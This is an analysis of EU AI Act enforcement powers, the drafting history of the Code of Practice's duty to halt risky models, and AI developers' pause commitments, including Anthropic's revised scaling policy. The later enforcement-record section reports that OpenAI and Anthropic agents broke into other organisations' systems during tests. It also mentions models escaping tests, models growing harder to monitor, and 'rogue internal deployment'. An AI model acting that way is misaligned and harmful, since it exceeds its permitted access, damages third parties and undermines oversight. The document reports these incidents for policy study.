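The Commission prefers to start informally. Its FAQ, *The Commissions’ enforcement powers related to AI Act obligations*, calls technical compliance dialogues its "first tool of choice". The AI Office held these talks with providers for a year before it had any power to compel them, and it planned to continue or even intensify the talks afterwards. It may use its formal powers if the talks are not enough.

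The Commission's first formal power is to request information under Article 91. According to Mondaq, each request must state its legal basis, its purpose, the information required, the deadline and the possible fines. To check a decision under Measure 4.2, the AI Office could ask for the original test results and the company's records of why it decided to proceed.

If the answers are insufficient, the AI Office can evaluate the model under Article 92. It can also do so to investigate a systemic risk, for example after a formal warning from the Scientific Panel, a body of independent experts (Christoph, 2026, *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?*).

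The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026) sets out the details of these evaluations. It lets the Commission demand access to the model's weights, its source code and the infrastructure that hosts it, including every level of access that the provider's own employees have. The Commission can also make the provider switch off any logging that would track its use of the model. Otherwise the provider could see which weaknesses the Commission was looking for and fix only those.

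The Commission may appoint outside experts to run the tests. When it judges their independence, it must consider contracts they have had with any provider over at least the previous 12 months, but it doesn't have to exclude everyone with such a contract. This discretion is probably useful, because few people can test the most advanced models properly, and many of them presumably learned how by working for the companies that make them.

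An evaluation can show what a model can do and how easily its safeguards fail, but not what level of risk is acceptable, because the Act sets no such level. The Commission would have to argue that point separately, and the company would probably answer with the justification in its Framework.

### Turning a promise into an obligation

The AI Office may start a structured dialogue with the provider before requesting any measure. If the provider then offers commitments to mitigate a systemic risk, the Commission can make them binding by decision and declare that it has no further grounds for action. Christoph compares this to EU competition law, where companies often offer to change their behaviour so that the authorities will end a case without finding an infringement.

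This is the clearest way for a promise like the one in Measure 4.2 to become legally binding. A company could offer to supply its model only to vetted security firms until a new filter had passed independent tests. The company would then have a specific obligation with a specific end point, which Measure 4.2 does not provide.

The Commission can reopen closed proceedings if a company breaks a binding commitment or gave it misleading information, or if the model's systemic risks change significantly. But Article 101 doesn't list a broken commitment as a separate ground for a fine, so the Commission would presumably have to prove a breach of Article 55, or request a measure under Article 93 and fine the company for ignoring it.

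### Requesting that a company withdraw a model

Article 93, of which *EU AI Act* is an unofficial copy, allows the Commission to request three kinds of measure "where necessary and appropriate". It can request that a provider:

1. take appropriate measures to comply with Articles 53 and 54, which cover duties such as documentation and copyright;
2. implement mitigation measures, if an evaluation has given rise to "serious and substantiated concern of a systemic risk at Union level"; or
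3. restrict the supply of the model, withdraw it or recall it.

Article 93's threshold of serious and substantiated concern applies only to requests for mitigation measures. To request a withdrawal, the Commission has to show only that withdrawal is necessary and appropriate. On a literal reading, the Commission therefore needs more evidence to request a mitigation such as a better filter than to request that a company take the whole model off the market.

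A provider would object, and could argue that if the milder measure requires an evaluation and a serious concern, the harsher one must require at least as much. The Commission could reply that the legislators attached that condition to the milder measure but not to the harsher one.

The literal reading seems better, but the difference is smaller than it looks because it would be hard to show that a recall was necessary without an evaluation or equally good evidence. The difference matters most in an emergency. If criminals were already using a model to attack hospitals, under the literal reading the Commission could request its withdrawal based on incident reports, without first spending weeks on tests.

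The first measure also doesn't mention Article 55. If a company's risk assessment is poor but no evaluation has yet raised a serious concern, the Commission can't use Article 93 just to request a better assessment. It has to negotiate, evaluate the model, request a market restriction or pursue a fine.

The Commission's requests are in effect orders, because it can fine a provider that refuses. However, it cannot switch off a model itself, so a company willing to pay the fine could go on selling.

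It is less certain how long a company could afford to keep disobeying. Article 101 expressly allows fines, but it mentions periodic penalty payments, which grow for as long as a company disobeys, only in its rule on setting the amount. The AI Omnibus of July 2026 expressly gave the Commission the power to carry out inspections and impose periodic penalties for AI systems that a company builds on its own model (Rijo, 2026, *EU draft lets AI Office restart 5-year fining clock*). A chatbot from a large developer would normally qualify. But those powers are for enforcing the rules on AI systems, so they may not help much against a breach of Article 55, which concerns the underlying model.

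### Stopping a model urgently

The implementing regulation also lets the Commission order interim measures before it opens proceedings, including preventing a provider from making a model available on the market. The case must be urgent because of a risk of serious damage to health, safety or another public interest that the Act covers. The Commission must also make a prima facie finding of infringement, meaning that a breach of the Act looks likely on a first examination.

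This power may be vulnerable in court. Article 93 doesn't mention interim measures, and the Commission introduced them in a regulation based on its authority to set detailed arrangements for evaluations and proceedings. A provider could argue that banning a product is much more than a detailed arrangement. The Commission would probably answer that proceedings are of little use if the harm happens before they end. Article 101 also doesn't list disobeying an interim measure as a ground for fines, so the Commission would again have to base any fine on the underlying infringement.

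The Commission would also need to know about the danger in time. The Model Report normally arrives only on release, so the Commission's best early warning may be what the company says in public. According to cash.ch's *Brüssel fordert Infos von OpenAI und Anthropic wegen KI-Angriffen*, the technology commissioner, Henna Virkkunen, said in October 2026 that a company that calls its system very dangerous shouldn't put it on the market, though she thought such warnings might be partly marketing.

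That is close to the idea behind Measure 4.2, but it is too simple as a legal test. When companies describe a model as dangerous, they usually mean the model without its safeguards, and they sell it with the safeguards in place. So the Commission would have to show that the safeguards weren't good enough.

### How large a fine can be

The maximum fine under Article 101 is 3% of the provider's worldwide turnover in the preceding financial year or €15 million, whichever is higher. The 3% limit therefore applies to providers with a turnover above €500 million.

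| Turnover in the preceding year | 3% of turnover | Maximum fine |
|---|---|---|
| €100 million | €3 million | €15 million |
| €500 million | €15 million | €15 million |
| €20 billion | €600 million | €600 million |
| €300 billion | €9 billion | €9 billion |

For a large company, the maximum fine is about 11 days' turnover. If the company is growing quickly, the maximum is a smaller share of its current turnover. For example, if turnover has risen from €20 billion to €60 billion in a year, the maximum is still based on the earlier figure. It is €600 million, or less than four days' turnover at the new rate. Such a company might decide that keeping its best model on sale was worth the fine.

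For a conglomerate, the maximum fine can be much larger relative to AI revenue, because the company's total turnover counts. Suppose a company has a turnover of €300 billion, of which only €10 billion comes from AI. The maximum fine would equal nine-tenths of its AI revenue for the year.

Christoph gives a lower maximum of 1% of turnover or €7.5 million for companies that ignore an information request or deny access to a model, but this appears to be a mistake. Mondaq puts the maximum for those offences at 3% or €15 million under Article 101, and traces the lower figures to Article 99, which covers misleading information about AI systems.

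The size of a fine depends on the nature, gravity and duration of the infringement. Article 101 also requires the Commission to take into account any commitments the company made under a code of practice. It doesn't specify whether these commitments should raise or lower the fine, though Bertuzzi reported in 2025 that signatories could expect smaller fines.

A reduction makes sense for a signatory that followed the Code carefully and made an honest mistake in its risk assessment. It makes much less sense for one that broke Measure 4.2, because that company failed to keep the commitment it would be getting credit for. The Commission could reasonably treat that failure as making the infringement more serious.

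Before it can impose a fine, the Commission must send the provider its preliminary findings and allow at least 21 days for a written reply. It has five years to impose the fine, starting when the infringement ends if it continued over time. Under the rules as reproduced in the Future of Life Institute's *Evaluations and Proceedings Implementing Act*, each information request, request for model access, invitation to a structured dialogue or opening of proceedings restarts the five years, normally up to a total of ten. A provider therefore can't escape a fine by retiring the model once the Commission starts asking about it.

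### Companies that did not sign, and older models

All these powers apply equally to companies that haven't signed the Code. Meta, for example, has made no promise under Measure 4.2, but the Commission can still request that it withdraw a model from the EU and fine it if it refuses. But the Commission would have no broken promise to cite as evidence, and Meta couldn't rely on the Code to show compliance, so they would have to argue about what Article 55 itself requires.

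According to Christoph, the Commission's guidelines warn companies that don't sign the Code to expect more information requests and to provide more detail in reply. Mätzler, in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*, writes that the AI Office expects providers either to have signed the Code or to be complying with its three chapters in another way. His firm represents providers, so he has seen the Office's approach first-hand. If he is right, the Code is becoming the standard for all providers, and those that don't sign will need something that has the same effect as Measure 4.2.

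A model's release date can matter more than whether the company signed the Code. Companies have until August 2027 to bring models marketed before August 2025 into compliance. Until then, the Commission would find it difficult to fine a company over such a model for failing to meet Article 55, or to order interim measures, which require a likely infringement.

It is less clear whether the Commission could request the withdrawal of an older model during this period. The wording of Article 93 doesn't make withdrawal conditional on a breach, so a sufficiently dangerous model might justify a request. The provider would argue that the extra time is pointless if the Commission can remove the model anyway. The question will no longer matter once the extra time runs out.

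### The record since August 2026

The Commission demanded information from leading developers within weeks of gaining its new powers. Euractiv's *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité* first reported the demand in August. Mondaq dates the requests to 29 August, but Mätzler gives 24 August, which is more likely because the 29th was a Saturday.

Virkkunen said that about 10 companies with the most advanced models received requests about safety, and about 20 received requests about copyright and training data (TVN24's *Unia Europejska chce zaostrzyć nadzór nad sztuczną inteligencją*). Mondaq puts the copyright group alone at more than 30, but other reports give that figure for both groups combined, which fits her account better. She confirmed that the recipients included OpenAI, Anthropic and companies from China.

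According to *‘AI must remain under human direction’* (Constantin, 2026), the safety questions covered security (including whether models run in environments they can't break out of), external evaluation, and the monitoring of how people use the models. Answers on all three provide evidence for a decision under Measure 4.2. As Virkkunen described them, none of the questions directly addresses why a company decided that a model's risks were acceptable.

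By 11 October, the Commission was reviewing answers from more than 30 companies, Arab48 reported. Arab48 also noted that a request for information doesn't establish that a company has broken the law.

OpenAI and Anthropic were in a more serious position because their agents had broken into other organisations' systems during tests. According to Constantin's summary of a Euronews report, both companies had already handed over documents voluntarily, but the AI Office considered these insufficient. *EU's AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (Euronews, 2026) described the EU as investigating the two companies and raised the question of whether the Act covers models that escape from a test.

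On 6 November, the Commission sent OpenAI and Anthropic further questions. Diário de Notícias' *Bruxelas quer mais explicações da OpenAI e da Anthropic* quotes Virkkunen as saying the Commission wanted to know how many incidents there had been, which had happened in Europe, which models had caused them and how the companies had corrected their practices. According to Uuk (2026) in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*, the Commission also asked about reports that new models are becoming harder to monitor.

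Virkkunen told reporters on 9 November that all the companies had answered the August requests and that the AI Office was still analysing their answers. She described investigations as a possible next step (ECO's *Bruxelas volta a questionar OpenAI e Anthropic sobre incidentes com IA* (2026)). This suggests that the "investigation" in the October headlines was a request for information, not yet a formal proceeding that could end in a fine.

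By early December, there was no public sign that the Commission had gone further by evaluating a model under Article 92, requesting a measure under Article 93 or imposing a fine under Article 101. The Brussels Times' *EU bans non-consensual AI-generated nudes amid gender violence pushback* (2026) reports that the Commission sent requests to Google, Apple and Meta on 2 December about apps that create fake nude images, but it sent them under the Digital Services Act, the EU's law on online platforms.

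### Staff, speed and political will

Christoph doubts that the AI Office has enough people. He describes its unit for models with systemic risk as small, and the supply of qualified outside evaluators as even smaller. He cites a report by Pour Demain, a policy organisation, that recommends at least 160 staff for supervising general-purpose models by 2030. Meanwhile, the Omnibus has given the Office AI systems to supervise as well as models.

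The Commission says it has brought in expertise. The European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* (2026) lists a Scientific Panel of 60 independent experts and a lead scientific adviser, Alessandro Abate of the University of Oxford. The Commission has also opened a secure channel for whistleblowers and another for companies that build products on someone else's model to report infringements.

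This is a reasonable answer to the concern about expertise but a less convincing one to the concern about workload. Panel members can advise on difficult questions, but someone still has to read the companies' replies, compare them and write a decision that can withstand a court challenge. Eleven weeks after it sent the August requests, the AI Office was still analysing the answers. Virkkunen has said that evaluating such advanced models takes a lot of talent and time.

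Delay weakens an order to withhold a model more than it weakens a fine. A fine can still deter other companies years later, but withdrawing a model is useful only while people are using it. The closest precedent Christoph gives is the Digital Services Act. The Commission opened proceedings against X within months of the rules taking effect, but none of its early cases led to a fine in the first year. At that pace, a developer would probably have replaced its model before the Commission reached a decision. Interim measures could solve this if the Commission is willing to use them.

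It is too early to conclude that the Commission lacks the will to enforce the rules. It sent formal requests for information only three weeks after it gained its powers, and it followed up with the two companies whose agents had caused the most trouble. But requesting information is the easiest step politically. Restricting a leading American model would be much harder, particularly while the EU is trying to interest the United States in a global agreement on AI.

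Uuk reports that the civil society groups Future Society, CeSIA and Pour Demain wrote an open letter to EU leaders, calling for the Commission to follow its requests with evaluations and, where necessary, fines and the removal of models from the market. The groups also want the EU to be able to check what companies tell it, for instance about computing power and test results, because the most demanding obligations depend on the companies' own declarations.

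The second demand seems more urgent. Virkkunen acknowledged in November that the Commission had learned of some incidents from the press, and that companies are sometimes unaware of what their agents are doing. More information requests won't solve this problem, because a company can't report what it hasn't noticed. An evaluation under Article 92 would let the Commission examine a model without relying on its developer's account.

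## How the provision changed from the first draft to the final text

The first draft of the Code, from November 2024, let each company decide what would make it stop. The final text of July 2025 applies one rule to all signatories: they may proceed only if they have determined that the risks are acceptable. The drafters rewrote the provision several times and dropped some requirements that would have made companies prepare for a halt.

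### The drafters and their timetable

The AI Office divided the Code's 13 drafters among four working groups. According to the European Commission's *Third Draft of the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025), the Office selected them for their expertise, experience and independence, including having no financial interests. Three of the groups dealt with systemic risk. Matthias Samwald chaired the group on risk assessment, Yoshua Bengio chaired the group on technical safeguards, and Marietje Schaake, a former member of the European Parliament, chaired the group on governance inside companies.

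The process began on 30 September 2024 with a meeting of nearly 1,000 participants, according to the European Audiovisual Observatory's *First draft of the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*. Model providers had a workshop on 23 October. The experts presented their first draft on 14 November, and participants then had two weeks to comment. The second draft followed on 19 December and the third in March 2025. The final version was due by 2 May under the AI Act, but the Commission published it on 10 July, about ten weeks late.

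In the first two drafts, the provision on stopping was in the part on technical safeguards, which Bengio's group covered. The third draft moved it to the part on risk assessment, which Samwald's group covered. The move fits the change in the provision's content, from a fallback for when safeguards fail to the last step of the risk assessment.

### The four versions

| Feature | November 2024 | December 2024 | March 2025 | July 2025 |
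|---|---|---|---|---|
| Number | Measure 14 | Commitment 13 | Commitment II.5 | Commitment 4, mainly Measure 4.2 |
| Test for stopping | Conditions that the company writes | Safeguards don't keep a risk below an unacceptable level, or don't deal appropriately with a lower one | The company deems the risk unacceptable | The company hasn't determined that the risk is acceptable, or can foresee that it soon won't be |
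| Activities covered | Development and deployment | Development and deployment | Development, supply and use | Development, supply and use |
| Steps named | Don't proceed, remove from deployment, delete | Don't proceed, remove from deployment (unless openly released), switch to another model | Don't release, restrict, withdraw, recall, or deal with the risk in another way | Don't release, restrict, withdraw or recall |
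| Planning of safeguards | Match safeguards to risk tiers; update the Framework before training | Match safeguards to risk tiers | Have safeguards in place before the model reaches a tier | Describe the safeguards needed once the model reaches a tier |
| Outsiders' part in the decision | Say when they give input or must authorise it | Say whether they have a part; none required | Say whether they have a part; none required | Say whether they have a part, and how their input influences the decision |
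| Main qualifiers | "Appropriate" rigour when resuming | "If needed"; "any necessary" new assessment | "Appropriate steps"; "e.g." | "Appropriate measures"; "as necessary" |

### The test for stopping

Measure 14 of the first draft required a company to set out in its Framework the conditions under which development and deployment "will not proceed". The company was bound by these conditions because it had to implement the Framework, but it had a lot of freedom in choosing them. Another measure called for safeguards designed to keep risks below an "intolerable" level, but Measure 14 didn't require the company to stop if those safeguards failed.

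The European Commission's *Second Draft General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*, published in December 2024, was more definite. It required the Framework to say that the company would not go ahead if its safeguards couldn't keep a risk below an unacceptable level, or if they didn't deal appropriately with a risk under that level. A company might have satisfied the November text with a condition about biological weapons and nothing on cyberattacks. Under the December text, it would also have needed to say that it would stop for an unacceptable cyber risk.

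The March draft put the rule in the Code itself. A company that deems a risk unacceptable "shall take appropriate steps to bring such risk to an acceptable level". The company could therefore no longer argue that its Framework had no condition for the case at hand.

Under this version, it was still unclear what a company had to do when it couldn't tell whether a risk was acceptable. One measure applied to risks that the company deemed acceptable and another to risks that it deemed unacceptable. If two evaluations of a model's cyber abilities contradicted each other, the company could say that it had not deemed the risk unacceptable and release the model. This would have been somewhat hard to reconcile with its separate commitment to determine whether the risk was acceptable, but the duty to act would not clearly have applied.

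In Zacherl's copy of the final text, the company must act if the risks "are not determined to be acceptable", so unresolved evaluations now count against release. The final text also requires the company to act when a risk will foreseeably soon stop being acceptable. These seem to be the most important changes in the provision's history, because a company can nearly always find some uncertainty in the evidence about a new model, and by July that uncertainty could no longer help a company that wanted to release, as it could have in March.

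The final text is weaker in one respect because it drops a requirement, present in all three drafts, that companies consider reducing risks already below the limit. Under the March draft, a company that found a risk acceptable still had to decide whether the remaining risk warranted more safeguards before it proceeded. In the earlier invented example, the provider's safeguards passed with 96% against a required 95%. If a cheap extra filter would have raised this to 99%, the provider would have had to consider adding it under the March draft. Measure 4.2 allows the provider to leave it out, although Article 55 of the Act still requires it to mitigate systemic risks.

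### Benefits as a reason to go ahead

Under the first draft, a company whose model failed the company's own conditions could still continue after improving its safeguards "or through the presentation of a cost-benefit analysis". The company had to say in its Framework how rigorous such an analysis would be, and include the analysis in its report on the model.

Under the first draft, for example, a company that found its new model made cyberattacks easier could still have released it by showing that the model's skill at finding and fixing software flaws brought larger benefits. By December, showing larger benefits was no longer enough. Before resuming, the company had to put appropriate safeguards in place and then carry out any risk assessments needed to show that the risk was below the unacceptable level. The March and July versions don't restore the option of justifying a release by its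 benefits.

The drafters' note on the December changes does not mention this deletion, so their reason is unknown. They may have decided that a company with a valuable product would always find that the benefits outweighed the risks. They may also have thought that benefits belonged in the decision about which risks are acceptable.

The deletion still helps to explain why the final acceptance criteria don't mention benefits. The omission is less likely to be an oversight, since the drafters wrote a rule letting companies rely on benefits and then removed it. But this is only moderately good evidence. The December draft still encouraged companies to consider the benefits they would lose by adding safeguards, so the drafters had not decided that benefits were irrelevant. The drafts also have no legal force.

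### Development and internal use

All four versions cover development. The drafters kept the word while renaming, renumbering and moving the provision, which is good evidence that its inclusion in Measure 4.2 is deliberate.

The first two drafts paired development with "deployment". A company could have argued that giving a model to its own engineers didn't count as deploying it. The European Commission's third draft replaced "deployment" with making the model available on the market and using it, and the final text kept this. The drafters didn't explain the new wording in their notes. But in the same draft they added AI models to its list of possible insider threats, and they wrote that this change was meant to account for "rogue internal deployment". So they were thinking about internal use, although this doesn't settle the dispute over whether the AI Act covers models that never reach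 the market.

The March version also required a company to have procedures for noticing changes in risk "which warrant pausing development", such as automated tests that run throughout training. The company's Framework had to set out the steps for ceasing to develop or use a model. Neither requirement is in the final text. A signatory must still run lighter evaluations during training, but it doesn't have to decide in advance what would make it pause the run or who would give the order.

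### The steps a company must take

The first draft was the only one to mention deleting a model. It required companies to say when they would remove an existing model from deployment or delete it. Companies never had to choose deletion, so dropping the option reduced their obligations little, but it removed the only named step that would also have ended the risk of theft. The drafters gave no reason for the change, though there are obvious objections to deletion, since it can't be undone and researchers can't study or repair a model that no longer exists.

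The December draft introduced a process for removing a model and falling back on another. It applied only "where not openly released", so a provider of downloadable models would not have needed a withdrawal plan. The March draft kept this exception in the rules on Frameworks, but its new list of market steps included withdrawal and recall without exception. The final text has no exception for open models.

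The March list also ended with a catch-all option. A company with a dangerous model already on sale could restrict, withdraw or recall it, "or otherwise address the systemic risks". The company could therefore claim to have taken a permitted step without limiting supply, for example by hiring more people to look for misuse. But the draft did require a new risk assessment before the company continued to supply the model.

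In July, the drafters removed this alternative. They also joined the market steps, the new safeguards and the new assessment with "and", whereas the March version had presented several of the steps as examples. The words "as necessary" give a company some choice among the market steps, but much less than "otherwise address" did.

The December and March drafts required a company to work out in advance how it would move to another model. The final text dropped this requirement, so a company can satisfy the Code with a high-level description of its processes and no fallback plan. Without a plan, it may hesitate longer before switching off a model that its customers depend on.

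### Preparing safeguards before they are needed

The first draft required companies to update their Frameworks as necessary and have their evaluators ready before starting a training run. They also had to match safeguards to risk tiers and state where suitable safeguards didn't exist yet. But a company could still train a model that reached a dangerous tier before building the safeguards for it.

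The March draft would have prevented this by requiring the company to ask, at each milestone during training, whether the model could foreseeably reach a tier for which the company lacked adequate safeguards before the next milestone. If so, the company would have had to put those safeguards in place before the model reached that tier.

In the hypothetical training run described earlier, the provider could foresee at the second test that the model would pass the 50% tier before the third. The March draft would have required the provider to finish its safeguards for that tier before training the model that far.

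Looking ahead in this way mattered because milestones could be far apart. The first draft gave the example of a milestone at every four-fold increase in effective computing power. In the hypothetical run, one test would come at 2 × 10^25 operations and the next at 8 × 10^25, when training was over. The March draft suggested every two- to four-fold increase, among other options, and the final text gives no figure.

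The March draft also gave an example of a tier for models that could fully automate cyberattacks on the scale of a well-resourced state. Before its models reached this tier, a company would need security at SL4, a level meant to withstand attacks by states, from a scale by the research organisation RAND. The drafters noted that such security did not exist yet. A company with this tier in its Framework would have had to keep its models below it until somebody developed the security. The drafters said that they were only illustrating how a tier could look and not endorsing its content.

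The final Code requires only a general description of the safeguards a company would need "once each systemic risk tier is reached". A company can therefore train a model that reaches a tier before its safeguards are finished, as long as it can still judge the risk acceptable. This is reasonable for a filter against misuse, but much less so for protection against theft or loss of control, which is needed before release.

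Measure 4.2 partly makes up for this by requiring the company to act when a risk will soon stop being acceptable. But outsiders could have checked compliance with the March rule fairly easily by comparing the model's score with the tier and asking whether the safeguards were ready. Under the July rule, they also have to show that the company should have foreseen an unacceptable risk.

### The part played by outsiders

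The first draft required a company to say when its decisions would "have input or require authorisation from external actors", and named the AI Office as one such actor. One could read this as a step towards official approval of new models or only as a request for information.

The second draft required companies to disclose whether outsiders took part, but specified that fulfilling the commitment "does not require such involvement or authorisation". The drafters wrote in their note that they had clarified this in response to feedback. The later versions keep the same approach. This doesn't seem to be a major retreat, because the first draft didn't clearly require authorisation either.

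The change in timing seems more serious. The first draft required companies to send the AI Office their report on a model before making the decision the report concerned, and in particular before placing the model on the market. The AI Office could not have vetoed the decision, but it could have objected while the company was still deciding. Under the final text, the AI Office may not see the report until the model is on the market.

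The first draft also committed companies to publishing their Frameworks and model reports, with sensitive information redacted. Because the Frameworks included the conditions for stopping, journalists and researchers could have compared those conditions with what the company did. The final Code requires companies to publish only summaries, and not in every case.

### What is known about the reasons

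The notes that the drafters attached to the second and third drafts explain only some of the changes to this provision.

| Change | Reason in the drafters' notes |
|---|---|
| More detail on the decision process, and a new measure on releasing in stages (December) | Response to feedback |
| No outside input or authorisation required (December) | Response to feedback |
| No cost-benefit route, no deletion (December) | None |
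| Stopping provision merged with the risk assessment (March) | To streamline the process |
| New name, "systemic risk acceptance determination" (March) | To avoid confusion with evaluations of the model |
| A direct duty to act on unacceptable risks (March) | None |

Commitment 4 in the final Code has no note on changes, so it contains no official explanation for the duty to proceed "only" if the risks are acceptable, or for the removal of the fallback plan and the March rule on preparing safeguards.

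In March, the drafters also removed the second draft's requirement that companies define their risk tiers on a fixed scale comparable across signatories, because it contradicted the freedom they had given companies to define tiers in different ways. A common scale would have let the AI Office see directly that one company would stop at a lower level of risk than another. The Office now has to work out how each company's tiers relate to everybody else's.

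The notes also don't show who wanted which changes, because they refer to "feedback", "stakeholders" or "some respondents" without saying whether these were companies, civil society groups or others. The survey on the first draft drew 354 responses and the one on the second drew 336, but in the feedback form for the first, *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2024), the European Commission promised to keep responses confidential. It asked participants to rate each measure, from "should be removed in its entirety" to "close to where it needs to be", and allowed only 500 characters to explain a rating for the measures on identifying risks.

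Politicians also had some access to the drafters. The European Commission's timeline lists a briefing for the AI Board on 10 December 2024 and an invitation for the chairs to the European Parliament the next day, about a week before the second draft came out. In their notes, the drafters don't attribute any change to either meeting. The notes also don't support the assumption that companies lobbied for every change that weakened the provision, or that civil society lobbied for every change that strengthened it.

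### Whether the duty became stronger

The duty arguably only became clearer. In every version, companies decided for themselves what counted as an acceptable risk, and the duty covered both development and release. The March draft already required a new assessment before a company went ahead. The drafters described their largest reorganisation of the provision as streamlining. *From Code to Compliance* (Soder and Prović, 2025) summarises the final text as requiring companies to decide explicitly whether to proceed with deployment, add safeguards or halt development, a summary that would also fit the second draft.

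Under the November 2024 draft, a company could have released a model whose risks it considered intolerable and still complied with the Code, if its conditions didn't cover the case or its cost-benefit analysis favoured release. Under the March 2025 draft, it could still have tried to release a model whose risks it was unable to judge. The final text permits neither.

The duty arguably became weaker because companies no longer have to finish their safeguards before a model reaches a dangerous tier, prepare a fallback, or send the AI Office a report before they decide. Soder and Prović add that earlier drafts had whistleblower provisions, while the final Code only refers to the existing EU directive, which probably wouldn't protect employees in the United States. This matters because the duty covers training, when employees may be the only people who know that a company should have paused.

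On balance, the duty became stronger. The final text requires a company to stop even if it has no plan for stopping, while the first draft let the company decide whether to stop, however good its plan. But the requirements that were dropped would have made the duty easier to carry out and check. The March rule on safeguards would be the most useful one to restore, at least for security and loss of control.

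## How the duty compares with companies' own promises to pause

Before the Code existed, most of the large AI developers had promised to hold back dangerous models. At the AI summit in Seoul in May 2024, 16 companies, including Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft, Mistral AI, OpenAI and xAI, signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments. Each agreed to set thresholds beyond which a model's severe risks would be intolerable, and promised "not to develop or deploy a model or system at all" if it couldn't keep the risks below them.

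Like Measure 4.2, the Seoul commitment covers development as well as release and lets each company choose its own risk limit. But it requires a company to stop only "in the extreme", when its mitigations can't keep the risk low enough, whereas under Measure 4.2 a company must stop whenever it hasn't determined that the risk is acceptable. A company with two contradictory test results could therefore continue under the Seoul wording but not under the Code. The Seoul commitment also can't be enforced by any regulator.

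The companies agreed in Seoul to publish safety frameworks explaining how they would keep their promises. Those frameworks now differ a good deal in what would make each company stop, and Anthropic's has changed the most.

### The promise Anthropic dropped

Anthropic's promise used to be the closest to Measure 4.2. Its *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025) described itself as a public commitment "not to train or deploy models capable of causing catastrophic harm unless" the company had measures to keep the risks "below acceptable levels". This version was in force when Anthropic signed the Code, so Measure 4.2 added little to what the company had already promised.

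Version 3.0 of Anthropic's policy, which took effect on 24 February 2026, removed that commitment. The July update, *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), attributes the change to a collective action problem. The old policy required Anthropic to reduce its own models' risks to acceptable levels whether or not other developers did the same. Anthropic argues that if it stopped while less careful companies carried on, the companies with the weakest protections would set the pace, and it would lose its ability to do safety research. It acknowledges that this situation "has not yet arisen" but considers it likely enough to prepare for.

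The new policy separates what Anthropic will do alone from what it recommends for the industry. Most of the demanding standards are recommendations. For example, a developer whose model could help people with basic technical training make biological weapons should have a strong argument that neither use nor theft of the model will make individuals or small teams significantly more likely to cause a catastrophe. Anthropic expects to meet this standard, but says of its recommendations in general that it "cannot commit to following them unilaterally".

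The policy also introduced a Frontier Safety Roadmap and Risk Reports. The roadmap sets public goals for improving safety, but these are "not hard commitments". In the Risk Reports, due every three to six months, Anthropic analyses the risks of its models and explains whether it believes the benefits justify them.

Semafor reported in *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (February 2026) that Anthropic would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor.

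*Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, a personal post by someone at Anthropic, argues that the change is smaller than it looks. Anthropic could always revise the policy, and earlier versions already warned that it might drop key commitments if other developers didn't make similar ones.

Under its old policy, Anthropic would have had to publicly weaken its promise to pause at the moment it wanted to go ahead, when journalists and its own staff could ask whether competition really left it no choice. The new policy already permits it to go ahead, so it no longer has to change the promise first.

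GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0* concludes that it is better, on balance, for a company to be honest about its constraints than to retain commitments it won't follow. It also raises the concern that other companies will use the change as an excuse to weaken their own commitments. Both points seem right. A promise that everybody expects the company to break gives little assurance, but Anthropic's rivals can now say that even the company best known for this kind of policy thought a unilateral pause was unwise.

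Anthropic's argument is also stronger for the risk of misuse than for the risk of loss of control, because a careless rival doesn't make Anthropic's own models easier to control.

### What Anthropic still promises

An appendix to the current policy lists three situations in which Anthropic's commitments depend on its competitors:

- **Anthropic is ahead.** It has, or will imminently have, a "highly capable" model, and has clear evidence that no competitor soon will. It will then delay development and deployment as needed until it has a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained, but only "until and unless we no longer believe we have a significant lead".
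- **All its close competitors are careful.** Anthropic has strong evidence that every competitor with a highly capable model, or about to have one, can make a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained. It will then delay as needed until its own protections are at least as good as theirs.
- **One competitor has a better safeguard.** If Anthropic could match it at a similar or lower cost, it will make a significant effort to do so, but won't necessarily delay anything.

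The list leaves out the case that matters most, in which Anthropic is level with a competitor whose safeguards are poor. Anthropic's policy doesn't commit it to a delay in that case. Anthropic says only that it "would strongly consider pausing" in cases the list doesn't cover. It added a clarification to this effect in April 2026, after readers found the February text unclear (Anthropic (2026)).

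If Anthropic goes ahead in such a case, it must follow a stricter procedure. Normally, the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, the employee in charge of implementing the policy, decide whether a Risk Report is adequate and what to do about development and deployment. But if the decision depends heavily on the argument that other companies' models make Anthropic's contribution to the risk relatively small, the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a separate body that helps oversee the company, must also approve the report. The report must then compare Anthropic's models and safeguards with those of its competitors, and explain what the company has done to warn the public and encourage regulation.

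The definition of "highly capable" also narrows the first two commitments. A model qualifies if it could replace all of Anthropic's research scientists and engineers at no more than five times the cost. It also qualifies if AI progress has become dramatically faster, probably for reasons related to automating AI research. This means roughly twice the fastest sustained rate that Anthropic observed before AI contributed significantly to the work. In the policy's example, computing power and algorithms together normally bring a ninefold improvement in a year. At twice that rate, two years of progress would fit into one, for an 81-fold improvement (9 × 9).

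Anthropic may be getting close to this second condition. In November 2026, METR estimated that the company was improving its models' ability to do well-specified tasks about twice as fast as a year earlier, and its researchers believed that help from AI was much of the reason (WPXI's *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*).

METR's finding doesn't show that Anthropic has crossed its threshold. Well-specified tasks are only part of a model's capabilities, and under the policy it also matters whether the trend seems likely to accelerate further. But AI was already helping Anthropic's researchers a year ago, so a comparison with a period before such help might show an even larger increase. Whether Anthropic has crossed the threshold is important because the first two commitments to delay don't apply to any model below it, however good the model is at hacking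 or biology.

Some of Anthropic's other commitments don't depend on its competitors. For biological and chemical weapons, it promises to maintain or improve its current protections, which include filters, vetting for users who need access to dangerous material, and controls against theft. Measure 4.2 adds a duty to withhold a model if such protections turn out to be inadequate. Anthropic doesn't promise this in its policy.

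Anthropic has done more than its policy requires. Global News' *Anthropic looks to put ‘speed limit’ on AI improving itself, CEO says* reports that the company delayed the initial training of its next model by at least six weeks. Anthropic will also keep each new frontier model away from work on later models for 14 days. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, had recommended 60 to 90 days. The shorter period suggests that competition affects even Anthropic's voluntary precautions.

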